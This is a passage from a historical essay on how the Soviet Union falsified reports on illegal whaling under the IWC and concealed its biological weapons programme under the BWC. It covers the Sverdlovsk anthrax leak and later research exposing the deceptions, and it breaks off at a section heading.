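The size and growth of the Soviet fleet were a weaker clue at the time than they seem now. When the five whaling countries settled their shares of the catch limit in 1962, the Soviet Union had four fleets for its 20 per cent, while Japan and Norway had seven each for 33 and 32 per cent, slightly less per fleet. Every large whaling country had more ships than its share required. The Soviet Union stood out because it was adding ships while the stocks were declining, but outsiders could suppose that a state industry was whaling at a loss. Soviet ships could also legally hunt sperm whales, which did not count towards the limit.

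The mismatch became harder to explain when the IWC cut the limit to 4,500 units for 1965–66. The Soviet share, one fifth, came to 900 units, or 225 for each fleet. By then Japan had bought up other countries' fleets for their quotas, and Norway had cut its own fleets to four. In 1964–65 each Japanese or Norwegian fleet had a quota of about 7 per cent of the catch, compared with 5 per cent for each Soviet fleet. The true Soviet share was much larger than 20 per cent. In 1962–63 it was about 34 per cent, or 4,353 of the 12,844 units caught.

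In the 1950s the Soviet delegation voted against opening an Antarctic sanctuary to whalers and for lower catch limits. Some Norwegians found this suspicious, and at meetings in Norway in 1960 whaling companies and officials discussed the charge that the Soviet Union wanted strict limits because it ignored them itself and they would restrain only its competitors. The charge fits what researchers later found, but a country that sincerely wanted to protect whales would have voted the same way. In 1959 the Japanese scientist Masaharu Nishiwaki rejected the opinion that it was better to catch as many whales as possible than to leave them to the Soviet fleets. He did not believe that the Soviet Union would deplete a stock on which its own industry depended.

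### The evidence in the figures

In the early 1960s the IWC asked three outside experts, Holt, Douglas Chapman and Kay Radway Allen, to make its first formal assessment of the Antarctic stocks. One of the main measures used by the Committee of Three, as members called it, was catch per unit of effort, the number of whales killed for a given amount of hunting. This figure falls as a stock shrinks, because catcher boats take longer to find each whale. The average length of the catch falls too, because whalers kill the biggest animals first. Both figures declined steadily in every country's data except the Soviet Union's, which were, in Holt's words, "all over the place".

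This was better evidence than a sighting because it came from the Soviet returns themselves, not from one ship on one day. It showed that the figures were unreliable but not why, since careless record-keeping can also produce erratic numbers. The committee left out most of the Soviet catch and effort data and worked from the rest. This was a sensible way to measure the decline of the stocks, and the assessment led the IWC to cut the catch limit to 9,000 units for 1963–64 and later to 4,500. Leaving the data out also let the committee finish its work without finding out what was wrong with them. Alexei Solyanik, the Soviet fleet commander, had encouraged this at an IWC meeting, telling Holt that the committee "should not waste too much time" trying to work out the Soviet figures.

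Soviet officials supplied the most precise clue by mistake. Under a programme named after Britain's Discovery Committee, researchers used a shotgun to fire numbered steel tags into whales. When whalers later butchered a tagged whale, they reported the number, and biologists could see where the whale had travelled. In 1962 Soviet officials reported the tags their fleets had recovered in the previous Antarctic season. They listed tag 15898 as coming from a sperm whale and tag 21815 from a fin whale, but the IWC's records showed that researchers had fired both into humpbacks.

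The tags provided an independent check on the Soviet returns for only two whales, because somebody outside Soviet control had recorded each whale's species before it died. Some people assumed that a clerk had copied the numbers wrongly. A misread digit could explain one mismatch, since it would produce the number of another tag, possibly one in a humpback. It is a less convincing explanation for two, especially since in both cases the returns replaced a humpback, which the rules restricted tightly, with a species that whalers could legally take. Nobody with the animal on deck would mistake a humpback for a sperm whale. But two whales could not show how many others the officials had relabelled.

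In 1965 Graeme Chittleborough, an Australian biologist who was then the leading authority on humpbacks, provided the missing evidence of scale. His method was in effect a material balance for two humpback populations. Whales lost from a stock have either died naturally or been killed by people. In an invented example, a stock loses 3,000 of its 10,000 whales in a year, and about 500 of them would have died anyway. Whalers must then have killed about 2,500, so if they reported only 500, about 2,000 whales are unaccounted for. Chittleborough found that the known catches could not explain the death rates he had calculated. After considering other possibilities, he concluded that someone was taking large numbers of humpbacks illegally. He did not name a country, but he cited the two Soviet tags.

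Chittleborough's calculation relied on estimated death rates and could not show who was responsible, but the tags could, so the two pieces of evidence were much stronger together. The IWC's own experts, the Committee of Three, had already reported a very sharp rise in deaths among the humpbacks that fed south of Australia, and the IWC "took note" of their final report at its 1963 meeting. Nobody at the IWC followed up either finding. Action in 1965 would have come too late for the Australian shore stations, but Soviet fleets were still killing protected whales, taking 4,489 humpbacks, 1,018 blue whales and 350 right whales in the 1964–65 Antarctic season.

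In 1964 the IWC's Scientific Committee also pointed out that very many whales, especially sperm whales, were reported at or just above the minimum legal length, and said that this often looked unnatural. The IWC's report on its 1965 meeting referred to "massive evidence" that whalers were breaking the 38-foot limit for sperm whales on a large scale, but did not describe the evidence or name a country. The IWC nevertheless went on using sperm whale returns, and lowered the minimum length in 1972 partly because of them.

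### Why nobody made a formal accusation

No government formally accused the Soviet Union at the IWC, partly because the convention had no procedure for reporting another country's infractions. Each government reported only those of its own whalers. According to Holt, the whaling countries strongly resisted any change that would have allowed observations from anyone else.

IWC members could use outside evidence when it suited them. In the 1950s the Japanese delegation gave the IWC documents proving that the Olympic Challenger, a factory ship owned by the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, had killed whales in forbidden places and seasons. But Onassis's fleet operated outside the IWC, so he could not threaten to leave.

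The Norwegians who discussed Soviet cheating in 1960 did not repeat the charge at the IWC, because they feared that the Soviet Union would withdraw and make any agreement impossible. The fear was reasonable, since Norway and the Netherlands had themselves left the convention in a dispute over quotas. While they were outside, each country set its own limit, and the fleets caught 15,512 units in 1959–60, well above the IWC's earlier limit of 14,500. The need to protect intelligence sources, which Carnegie and Carson stress, does not explain this silence.

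Everyone who suspected the Soviet Union seems to have greatly underestimated the cheating. If it had been as small as they thought, it would have made sense to tolerate it to keep a major whaling nation inside the rules. But the Soviet fleets were already hunting almost as if there were no rules, so a Soviet withdrawal would have made little difference to the number of whales killed in the short run. In hindsight, the best argument for patience is that the IWC could put observers on Soviet ships only while the Soviet Union remained a member.

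Some of the possible accusers also had something to hide. Norwegian whalers suspected that Japanese crews were breaking the minimum length rules. After the Soviet catches became public, Alexey Yablokov told Holt that, according to unofficial messages from Japanese colleagues, Japan's fleets had also falsified their figures on a large scale and Soviet officials had known about it. This is hearsay, although later work on Japanese length figures supports the claim of falsification. If this account is true, a Japanese delegate who accused the Soviet Union risked an accusation in return.

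### Seventeen years to get observers on board

Because nobody could report another country's violations from outside, Norway proposed at the Moscow meeting to put a foreign observer on each ship. Ivashchenko and Clapham again give the year as 1954, while Ivashchenko and colleagues give 1955. The later date fits the numbering of the meetings and the seventeen years that Ivashchenko and Clapham themselves count to the start of the scheme in 1972. Procedural requirements kept the proposal off the official agenda until 1957.

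Soviet whaling officials knew roughly how much of their catch they would lose under an observer. In a secret report on the 1961–62 season, scientists on the Sovetskaya Rossiya warned that international control might come in the very near future. According to a figure they cited from a whaling meeting in Moscow, the Soviet Antarctic fleets killed 60 per cent of their whales in breach of the rules. Under international control, the fleets would have to give up all of that catch. The scientists expected to lose humpbacks completely, and these made up 43 per cent of the ship's catch that season.

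In public, Soviet delegates rarely opposed the idea of observers, but they said something else had to happen first. From 1959 to 1961 they declined to attend meetings on the scheme, saying it would be "valueless" while any country whaling in the Antarctic remained outside the convention. Before the five whaling countries had agreed their quotas, Ishkov, then the Soviet commissioner, said observers on Soviet ships should come only from communist countries. After the five signed their quota agreement in June 1962, the delegates said no useful discussion could take place until all of them had ratified it, which took another year.

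In 1963 the IWC agreed draft rules that would let an observer watch all operations, establish the species, size, sex and number of the whales, and see every record immediately. The Soviet government then said that it could not carry out the scheme until the whaling countries had revised the national quotas. Japan, which had spent heavily on other countries' fleets to get their quotas, refused to discuss the quotas until everyone had accepted the rules for observers and a catch limit for 1964–65. In 1965 the Soviet delegation said it favoured observers for the coming season, provided that the scheme also covered land stations and that the countries reallocated the quotas "on a just basis". No observer had sailed under the agreement when it expired after the 1965–66 season.

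Later events suggest that the Soviet Union made the quota demand mainly to delay the observers. In 1966 the whaling countries redivided the catch and the Soviet share rose from 20 to 30.5 per cent, but observers did not go aboard for another six years. Ivashchenko and Clapham think delay was the more likely motive, though they allow that the Soviet Union may really have wanted a larger share.

Other countries helped the Soviet Union delay the observer scheme. In 1967 the Soviet delegation wanted one scheme for factory ships and land stations, while the other delegations wanted to regulate them separately. Because the scheme required amending the IWC's Schedule, which was slow, the IWC postponed the question again and did not approve the scheme until 1971. Tønnessen and Johnsen wrote that several countries showed a "remarkable degree of inventiveness in evading this issue".

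The delay let the Soviet fleets keep catching far more than their quota. In the last four Antarctic seasons before the observers came, from 1968–69 to 1971–72, the quota for the three Soviet fleets was below 1,000 units a season, but they caught 2,674, 2,570, 2,405 and 2,134. The total of about 9,800 units was at least two and a half times what they were allowed, and it does not include 30,828 sperm whales.

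### How the scheme leaked

The observers who sailed from 1972 had conflicts of interest. By agreement, Japan supplied the observers for Soviet fleets and the Soviet Union supplied those for Japanese fleets. The Japanese observers came from Japan's whaling industry, and Japan was buying whale meat from the Soviet fleets. A Japanese observer who reported a violation therefore endangered a supply of meat to his own country and could expect closer attention to Japanese ships in return.

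In a 2009 paper for the IWC's scientists, quoted by Ivashchenko and colleagues, the whale biologist Yuri Mikhalev and two colleagues reported that crews on the Sovetskaya Ukraina killed three minke whales and recorded them as two larger ones. The IWC limited the number of whales, but the ministry's production target depended on their weight, so by recording two whales the crews could count the weight of all three and use only two places in the quota. They called the unrecorded animals "green whales". They also recorded "air whales", which nobody had killed, to meet a catch target for a particular area or to account for products already in the hold.

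Some observers knew the catch figures were false. In Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*, Clapham says crews and observers treated the false entries like a football result. The Japanese observer would ask for the score, and the crew would tell him it was 3–2.

Crews distracted other observers. Hakai Magazine describes a party on a Soviet ship in the North Pacific in 1972, supposedly for the birthday of a crew member's absent wife. It was meant to keep the Japanese observer indoors drinking vodka while other men cut up a blue whale on deck. Catcher boats radioed ahead when they were bringing in an illegal whale, and according to Ivashchenko the crew needed to keep the observer away for only half an hour. The observer had to watch a ship that worked around the clock. Soviet whalers killed at least 17 blue whales in the scheme's first year.

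Mikhalev and his colleagues documented false minke records on only one fleet, though they thought the practice was probably common on others. The observer scheme still made a large difference. Unrestricted hunting of protected species stopped in 1972, and the remaining violations were small enough to conceal by distracting observers with a party. Even an observer with a commercial reason to look away was much harder to deceive on a large scale than a bureau in Norway that received only written reports.

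### How the truth came out

The disclosure began in 1992, when Peter Best, a South African biologist, complained to Robert Brownell of the US National Marine Fisheries Service that he had records of too few foetuses to publish a paper on pregnancy in southern right whales. Governments had protected the species since 1935, so biologists had only old whaling records and a few stranded animals to study. Brownell mentioned the problem to Yablokov, who said he could supply data on several hundred foetuses, more than any legal hunt could have produced.

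Yablokov made the matter public in late 1993, when he told 1,500 scientists at a marine mammal conference in Galveston, Texas, that the Soviet Union had hunted whales illegally for decades. (Ivashchenko and colleagues date the conference to November, while Clapham and Ivashchenko date the speech to December.) The editors of Berzin's memoir describe the speech as effectively a national confession. Revealing the secret whaling reports had been a crime in the Soviet Union, and Yablokov could speak only because that state no longer existed.

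A confession alone could not correct the catch record, so Brownell and Yablokov set out to find the true figures. Most came from four biologists who had watched the illegal catches from factory ships: Mikhalev, Alfred Berzin, Vyacheslav Zemsky and Dmitriy Tormosov. Tormosov's records were the most important. He thought it wrong to destroy original data, so he secretly saved more than 57,000 whale passports from burning. Most were from the Yuriy Dolgorukiy, and they cover fifteen years of that fleet's whaling. Researchers later found production and inspection reports in Russian public archives. The IWC has accepted the recovered figures as its official record.

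Some Japanese scientists disputed the corrected Soviet catch figures at the IWC, arguing that Soviet crews could not have processed so many whales in the time available. Ivashchenko and colleagues reply that the objection assumes Japanese methods. Japanese factory ships used far more of each carcass, while Soviet crews in the busiest seasons often stripped the blubber and threw the rest away. The Sovetskaya Ukraina could handle up to 100 humpbacks a day. The catches were therefore possible, and other evidence, such as the two humpback tags and the collapse of the stocks that Chittleborough studied, shows that they happened.

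### Testing Japan's figures against the Soviet records

The Soviet records also let researchers test other countries' catch reports. Researchers already knew that Japanese land stations had falsified their reports, because retired company staff and biologists had preserved the true records. No such records had surfaced for Japan's factory fleets. But Soviet and Japanese fleets had hunted sperm whales in the same oceans in the same years, so researchers could compare the lengths Japan reported with the true lengths of the Soviet whales.

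Ivashchenko and Clapham first compared Japan's reports with the true Soviet records for the North Pacific, in *What's the catch?* (2015). Japan reported that 1,525 of 1,568 female sperm whales (97.3 per cent) were of legal size. In the Soviet records, 824 of 12,578 were (6.6 per cent). *Study suggests Japan falsified whale hunting data during the 1960s* (Reed, 2015) described an even closer comparison from the study, in which Japan claimed thirty times as many legal-sized females in part of August 1969 as a Soviet fleet working in the same area.

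In *Stretching the truth*, Clapham and Ivashchenko (2016) repeated the test for the Southern Hemisphere, using Tormosov's records from the Yuriy Dolgorukiy and the lengths Japan had reported to the IWC. The minimum legal length was 11.6 metres until 1972. The table shows how many females fell into each size class before and after observers came aboard.

| Length of female | Soviet fleet, true, 1960–71 | Japan, reported, 1960–71 | Soviet fleet, true, 1972–75 | Japan, reported, 1972–79 |
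|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.0 m or less | 5,090 | 97 | 3,321 | 1,125 |
| 11.1–11.5 m | 293 | 16 | 661 | 388 |
| 11.6–12.0 m | 129 | 5,133 | 155 | 131 |
| 12.1–12.5 m | 18 | 473 | 15 | 20 |
| More than 12.5 m | 6 | 80 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5,536 | 5,799 | 4,153 | 1,665 |
| 11.6 m or more | 153 (2.8%) | 5,686 (98.1%) | 171 (4.1%) | 152 (9.1%) |

The abstract mistakenly gives Japan's share for 1960–71 as 98.5 per cent. The body of the paper gives 98.1 per cent, which matches the counts.

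Bunching just above a legal limit suggests falsification because the limit has no effect on how long whales grow. In the true Soviet records, the numbers fall steadily as length increases, including at the 11.6-metre limit. Someone falsifying a whale's length has no reason to add more than the whale needs to be legal, so falsified lengths pile up in the first legal size class, as they did in the Soviet returns. Japan reported 16 females in the half metre below the limit and 5,133 in the half metre above it. The Soviet fleet's true figures were 293 and 129. Honest measuring errors would go in both directions and blur the boundary between the two classes.

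Bunching alone does not prove false reporting. A crew that really did spare every undersized whale would also report very few below the limit, and most of its catch would be just above it, because few females grow much longer. Of the 153 legal females that the Soviet fleet caught, 129 were between 11.6 and 12.0 metres long. Clapham and Ivashchenko call it inconceivable that 88.5 per cent of a catch could lie within a single half metre, but a perfectly selective crew might have come close to that.

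Honest selection is very unlikely to explain the Japanese figures. If only 2.8 per cent of females were of legal size, as in the Soviet catch, Japanese gunners would have had to find and spare about 200,000 smaller females to kill 5,686 legal ones. They would also have had to judge the length of swimming whales almost perfectly by eye. Soviet production targets depended on weight, so Soviet whalers looked for the largest animals they could find, and avoidance does not explain why they caught few large females. The two countries hunted in the same waters, and both caught nearly all their females north of 50 degrees south.

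The figures for males also suggest false reporting. Japan reported that 10,433 of 10,479 males, or 99.6 per cent, were of legal size, compared with 75.3 per cent in the Soviet records. Adult males are much larger than females, but the young males that live with the females in warmer waters are not. Japan caught 3,660 males between 30 and 40 degrees south, where these young males and females live, and reported all but 27 as legal size.

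Clapham and Ivashchenko had predicted that legal-sized females would become rarer in Japan's returns once observers were on board, and the share did fall from 98.1 to 9.1 per cent. The fall is weaker evidence of earlier false reporting because the IWC lowered the minimum length to 9.2 metres in the same year, so an honest crew that had been sparing smaller females would have started to shoot them too. It does show that when Japanese fleets could take smaller whales and observers watched them measure, they caught females of much the same size as the Soviet fleet did.

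The comparison uses a single Soviet fleet and, unlike the North Pacific study, does not adjust for how much each side hunted. Such adjustments would be very unlikely to close a gap this large. It is unclear whether the Japanese fleets also hid whales or falsified their recorded sex, as Soviet officials did, and there is no document in which a Japanese crew admits to exaggerating lengths at sea.

Neither the 2016 paper nor Reed's article includes a reply from the Japanese government or the whaling companies. But some of the evidence on Japan's land stations came from within Japan. From 1999 the scientist T. Kasuya, later with the former whaling station manager I. Kondo, published accounts of how the stations had falsified the length and sex of sperm whales. The evidence on the factory fleets is still statistical. Clapham and Ivashchenko advise scientists not to use Japan's sperm whale figures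 in the IWC's database to estimate whale populations.

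## Soviet biological weapons and the denials of 1971 to 1991

In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the BWC, which banned biological weapons. A few months earlier its leaders had approved a large expansion of its programme to make them, and for the next two decades Soviet officials denied that the programme existed. Because the treaty did not require its members to report anything, these officials had far less to falsify than the whaling ministry, which had to make up detailed figures for the Bureau in Norway every season.

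### A ban without inspectors or declarations

The treaty grew out of a British proposal to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical weapons. Until then, negotiators had always dealt with the two together, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to the US Congress. Britain had already given up its offensive biological weapons programme when the United States announced on 25 November 1969 that it was ending its own. The Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty at first, changed its position in 1971, and then settled the final text with the United States. American and Soviet negotiators removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification.

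Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, recalled in his memoirs that the military disliked the treaty but told the diplomats to sign it, because without international controls nobody would find out. This is one defector's recollection, and it does not explain why the Americans also gave up inspection, but it fits what the Soviet military did next.

The lack of a ban on research also made cheating easier to explain away. Article I forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Making vaccines and preparing defences both count as justified. The same work on a dangerous microbe can therefore be legal or illegal, depending on what the government intends to do with the results. An inspector can count whales or weigh plutonium, but can only infer a government's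 purpose from the scale of the work, the equipment and the records.

The treaty entered into force on 26 March 1975, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross, or on 27 March, according to Leitenberg. Members then had nine months to destroy their biological weapons or convert them to peaceful use, but they did not have to say what they had owned or show that it was gone. The treaty had no secretariat to receive reports. A member that suspected another could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A government could therefore keep an illegal stockpile without falsifying a document by saying nothing about its weapons, but the Soviet government chose to make statements.

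Later attempts to add verification failed. Experts studied possible measures from 1991 to 1994, and a negotiating group then spent six years drafting a verification protocol. The United States rejected the draft in 2001 and renounced the whole process, according to slides Leitenberg prepared in 2013 for CISSM, his research centre at the University of Maryland.

### How the programme stayed hidden

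Leitenberg dates the Soviet expansion to the end of 1971, when the Central Committee of the Communist Party approved it. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, places the decision somewhere between 1969 and 1971, because Russia still keeps all the documents secret. Both trace the programme back to about 1928. The push for a new phase came partly from biologists, whose field had fallen behind in the Soviet Union. In 1971 several leading scientists told the Central Committee that genetic engineering could produce weapons that older methods could not. Leitenberg thinks they mainly wanted money for their field.

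Most of what outsiders know about the programme comes from scientists who worked in Biopreparat, its nominally civilian part. Some defected, and others published memoirs or gave interviews in Russia. Zilinskas points out that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership made its decisions. As a result, historians understand how the institutes kept their secret much better than why the leaders wanted biological weapons or whom they meant to use them against.

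The programme was too big to hide physically. Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health together had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a testing site on an island in the Aral Sea. Western intelligence could photograph the buildings, so the Soviet authorities hid what they were for. Their prepared cover story, which they called a legend, had two layers. Local people and most outsiders heard the open legend, that an institute did ordinary civilian research. This was partly true, since about 15 per cent of the work was civilian and served as cover. Staff who needed a better explanation heard the closed legend, that the institute was working on defence against biological attack. Only people with a special clearance officially knew that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, a Biopreparat institute in Siberia with 4,200 employees, 30 people had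 that clearance, according to the CISSM slides.

Far more than 30 people must have guessed that the work was for weapons. Igor Domaradski, who headed Biopreparat's research council, remarked that only someone very naive could have failed to see its purpose. But a scientist who had guessed had no document to show anyone. Two KGB departments at each institute controlled its records and all its communications, and institutes used post office box numbers instead of addresses.

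The authorities also controlled what their own people knew about the treaty. *Pravda* announced that it had entered into force but did not print Article I, which contains the ban, or Article II, which requires states to destroy their weapons. Biopreparat's scientists say that nobody told them about the treaty. Scientists at the defence ministry's institutes learned about it, but their superiors told them that the United States was breaking it and that their job was to defend the motherland. Political officers on Soviet whaling ships had used much the same argument, that every other country was cheating too.

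The programme also needed relatively few weapons in store, which reduced what an inspector might have found. Seven or eight factories stood ready to start production if a major war with the United States seemed near, and together they could have made thousands of tons of agent within a year of the order. A factory on standby looks much like one that makes vaccines or other microbial products.

### The statement of 1975 and the story about the meat

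Soviet leaders had long wanted the world to think that only capitalist states possessed these weapons. In 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov, the head of the armed forces, said in a speech that the Soviet Union was "fully prepared" to use poison gas and bacteriological weapons against an enemy that used them first. Zilinskas reports that the civilian leaders considered the statement a gross indiscretion.

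The first false statement under the BWC came when the Soviet Union ratified the treaty in February 1975. According to the CISSM slides, the Soviet government claimed it had nothing to report because the country "does not possess any" biological weapons. The slides do not identify the body that received the statement. The Soviet Union had neither destroyed its weapons nor closed its programme. The treaty did not require a statement, so the government volunteered the lie, and it risked little by doing so because nobody had the right to check.

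In April 1979, an outbreak of anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), where the defence ministry had a microbiology institute. When the United States asked in 1980 whether the institute had caused the outbreak, Soviet officials answered that people had caught the disease naturally, from the meat of infected animals. The Carter and Reagan administrations made six or seven formal protests. According to the slides, the Soviet foreign ministry replied with complaints such as "You are harming the BWC" and "You are destroying détente."

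The false story about the meat was plausible because anthrax is a disease of livestock, people do catch it from infected carcasses, and animals around Sverdlovsk had died of it that spring. Hospital and autopsy records could have refuted it, since people who eat contaminated meat develop the infection in the gut, while people who breathe in the spores develop it in the chest. But those records were inside the country, and the KGB took the hospital records. Soviet officials published only rudimentary information in 1980, according to an article by Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard. Between 1986 and 1988 Pyotr Burgasov, a former deputy minister of health, presented the meat story at a BWC meeting in Geneva and on a tour of the United States.

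The American government weakened its case by keeping most of its evidence secret. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a booklet for the public, set out the accusation about Sverdlovsk, but Meselson noted that the evidence and the government's evaluation of it remained largely classified, and he asked how solid the case was. Carnegie and Carson's argument that governments hold back evidence to protect their sources fits this episode well. Unlike the whaling countries, the United States accused the Soviet Union in public, but it could not show outsiders why they should believe the accusation.

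It also made much more doubtful accusations. The CIA's *Soviet Approach to CW/BW Arms Control* (1982) called it "incontrovertible" that the Soviet Union was directly implicated in the use of toxin weapons in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. Leitenberg's slides contradict this, at least for the fungal toxins at the centre of the charge, which he says the Soviet programme never produced. The same CIA paper was right that the Soviet Union was secretly preserving its ability to wage biological war. A reader in 1982 without access to the classified files could not have known which of the two accusations was sound.

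In their 2012 history of the Soviet programme, Leitenberg and Zilinskas judged American intelligence on it to be "meager and often of dubious value" in the 1970s and only a little better in the 1980s. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises their book. Satellites and intercepted messages, the national technical means that worked well for monitoring missiles, could not show what was going on inside a laboratory.

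### How researchers settled what happened at Sverdlovsk

Meselson tried for years to visit Sverdlovsk and investigate. In the Statecraft interview *How to catch a lab leak*, he recalls meeting Kiril Dumayev, an official of the Soviet commission for military industry, in Geneva and telling him he wanted to go. Dumayev answered, "Why not?" But Meselson and his colleagues did not reach the city until June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

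*The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*, published in *Science* in 1994, identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. The research team did not have the hospital records, so it relied on interviews with survivors and the families of the dead, names and dates from gravestones, and lists compiled by Russian officials. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept their notes on 42 autopsies. The notes described chest damage typical of inhaled anthrax, which was strong evidence against the Soviet claim that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak.

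They then mapped where the patients had lived and worked in the days before the outbreak. Most had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from the military microbiology facility to the southern edge of the city. Further south, sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in villages along the same line, up to about 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown from the north along that line on Monday 2 April 1979, shortly before the first people fell ill.

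Meselson and his colleagues concluded that anthrax spores had escaped into the air from the military laboratory. The cases lay along a straight line that began at the laboratory and followed the wind of a single day. Contaminated meat could not easily have produced this pattern, because it would have caused cases wherever people bought and ate it. An airborne release also explained the deaths of the animals, which the Soviet story had treated as the cause of the outbreak.

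The study relied on interviews about where people had been thirteen years earlier, and it may have missed some patients. These weaknesses could blur the pattern but are very unlikely to have created it, especially since the gravestones, autopsies, animal deaths and weather records came from separate sources. The study also could not show why the facility had the spores. A laboratory that tested vaccines might also work with anthrax, so the leak proved that the Soviet explanation was false but not that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

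### What the Soviet Union put in the yearly forms

The dispute over Sverdlovsk helped to create the BWC's only regular system of self-reports. According to BWPP, the unresolved allegations against the Soviet Union had badly damaged confidence in the treaty by the time its members met in Geneva in September 1986 for the second review conference. A European security conference in Stockholm was then agreeing on measures to make military activity more open, and the BWC's members took up the idea. They agreed to exchange information every year "to prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Experts worked out the details in April 1987, and members first exchanged CBM forms later that year.

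At first the forms covered four topics. States listed their research centres and laboratories that met very high safety standards or specialised in work related to the treaty, and they reported unusual outbreaks of disease. They were also supposed to encourage contact between scientists in different countries and the publication of research related to the treaty. No state had to declare whether it had ever had a biological weapons programme or how many factories it had for producing microbes. The members added forms on national defence programmes, past offensive and defensive work, and vaccine plants only at the next review conference, in September 1991, three months before the Soviet Union dissolved.

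The UN sent each year's forms to every member state, so American and British officials could read the Soviet declarations. The public could not normally see the forms, although the members had never agreed to keep them confidential. In the late 1980s the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute obtained the forms from the first three years, and in 1990 it published an assessment that criticised many of them as inconsistent and incomplete. BWPP describes interviews from 2000 and 2001 in which delegates indicated that governments did not systematically translate or analyse the forms they received. A state may file in any official UN language, so few people may have read a false form in Russian carefully.

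According to the CISSM slides, the Soviet Union presented its biological programme on the forms as purely defensive throughout Gorbachev's years in power. The institutes told their own staff the same story, the "closed legend". The declarations left out the offensive programme, including its weapons and the factories kept ready to produce on order. Some of these omissions did not breach the reporting rules, because the forms did not cover stockpiles or wartime production. But officials falsified the reports when they described an offensive programme as defensive, and the gaps in the forms made the lie easier to maintain.

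The Soviet Union was also one of the most regular participants. BWPP counts only eight states that submitted forms every year between 1987 and 2003, including Russia, with the Soviet Union's forms counted as its early ones. Sending nothing attracts attention, so a government with something to hide may take more care over its forms than an honest one that lacks the staff.

### A defector and a quiet protest

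Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late October 1989. British and American officials questioned him there for several months. He could tell them what the institutes were for, which they could not learn from satellites or official forms. He was the first senior person from the programme to reach the West, fourteen years after the treaty entered into force.

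Internal papers show that by November 1986 the Politburo, the party's highest body, was discussing its biological weapons under the name "Special Problems". The leadership had begun to worry about exposure because a chemical weapons treaty then under negotiation was likely to let foreign inspectors into Soviet facilities. The Politburo planned to destroy the stockpiles and the lines that filled the bombs within eighteen months but to keep the rest of the programme. The defence ministry and Biopreparat obtained one extension after another, and destruction apparently did not start until late 1989. The prospect of inspection under the chemical weapons treaty had done more than fourteen years of the BWC to make the leadership give up its stocks, but it also gave the leadership a reason to remove the evidence while continuing the research.

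Britain and the United States then made a joint protest, almost certainly in May 1990. According to Soviet papers published in translation by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the two countries' ambassadors delivered it on 14 May. The papers also include a memo about the programme that Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent to Gorbachev the next day. Leitenberg gives the date of the protest as 15 May in his slides but as mid-March in his testimony. March is probably a slip, since he counts the later protests from May.

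The two governments asked the Soviet Union to end the programme and said that they did not want a public discussion. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which President George Bush, Margaret Thatcher, their foreign ministers, their ambassadors or other senior officials privately raised the matter with Gorbachev or his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. Neither government wanted to weaken Gorbachev with a scandal while he was negotiating over German reunification, the Baltic republics were demanding independence, and Soviet cities were short of food. Norwegian whalers had kept quiet in 1960 for a similar reason, to avoid driving the Soviet Union out of an agreement they valued. But because the exchanges were private, the treaty's other members did not know what Pasechnik had said, and Gorbachev's denials did not damage his standing with them.

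### What Gorbachev and his officials replied

Gorbachev denied the programme to Bush, to Thatcher and to James Baker, the US Secretary of State. According to the CISSM slides, which do not record who heard which answer, he first said "I don't know, but I will find out", then "We don't have any", and then added, "But I hear that you do." Shevardnadze answered in the same way.

In Leitenberg's view, the Politburo papers leave no doubt that Gorbachev knew the Soviet Union had an illegal offensive programme. How much he knew about it is less clear. Zaikov's memo of May 1990 described the programme to him, but Leitenberg found that it contained some disinformation and a claim that the United States was doing the same. Military officials routinely lied to the Politburo, and the KGB controlled the information that reached Gorbachev, so he may have believed that the programme was smaller than it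 was, or closer to ending. But he must have known that it existed, and therefore that "We don't have any" was false.

Papers at the National Security Archive show that Shevardnadze, Zaikov and Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, also knew about the concealment and took part in discussions of it. Some diplomats disliked what they had to defend. In January 1990 Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, and Yazov took opposing positions in papers for the Central Committee, and the foreign ministry backed down.

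After the May protest, officials from Biopreparat and the military industry commission wrote the Soviet reply. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, took it to Karpov, who told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." Alibekov, who later moved to the United States and changed his name to Ken Alibek, called the document "a lie from beginning to end" in his memoirs. The foreign ministry handled the reply anyway. Both the officials who wrote the statement and those who had to present it abroad knew it was false, so this was falsification that could not be blamed on junior officials.

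A set of Soviet speaking notes, *Biological weapons*, shows how the denial developed over the following months. The notes are undated but probably come from the second half of 1990, because they answer questions that the US Secretary of State raised "in May and July" and look ahead to the 1991 review conference. The speaker was to say that no activity "at the present time" breached the convention, and then, "We have no biological weapons." Leitenberg writes that stockpiles still existed in 1990, though they were being destroyed. The words "at the present time" may have been meant to protect the speaker if evidence of earlier work came out. It is not certain that anyone delivered the reply in this form.

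In the notes, the Soviet Union also offered to arrange visits to any biological facility the Americans had named, invite American scientists to work there, sign a bilateral agreement on transparency, and consider making breaches of the convention a crime. A government with a secret programme could make this offer because the institutes had cover stories ready for visitors, the convention allowed defensive research, and the Americans could ask only about places they already knew of. The offer may also have been an attempt to gain time while the programme destroyed its stocks.

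### The first visits

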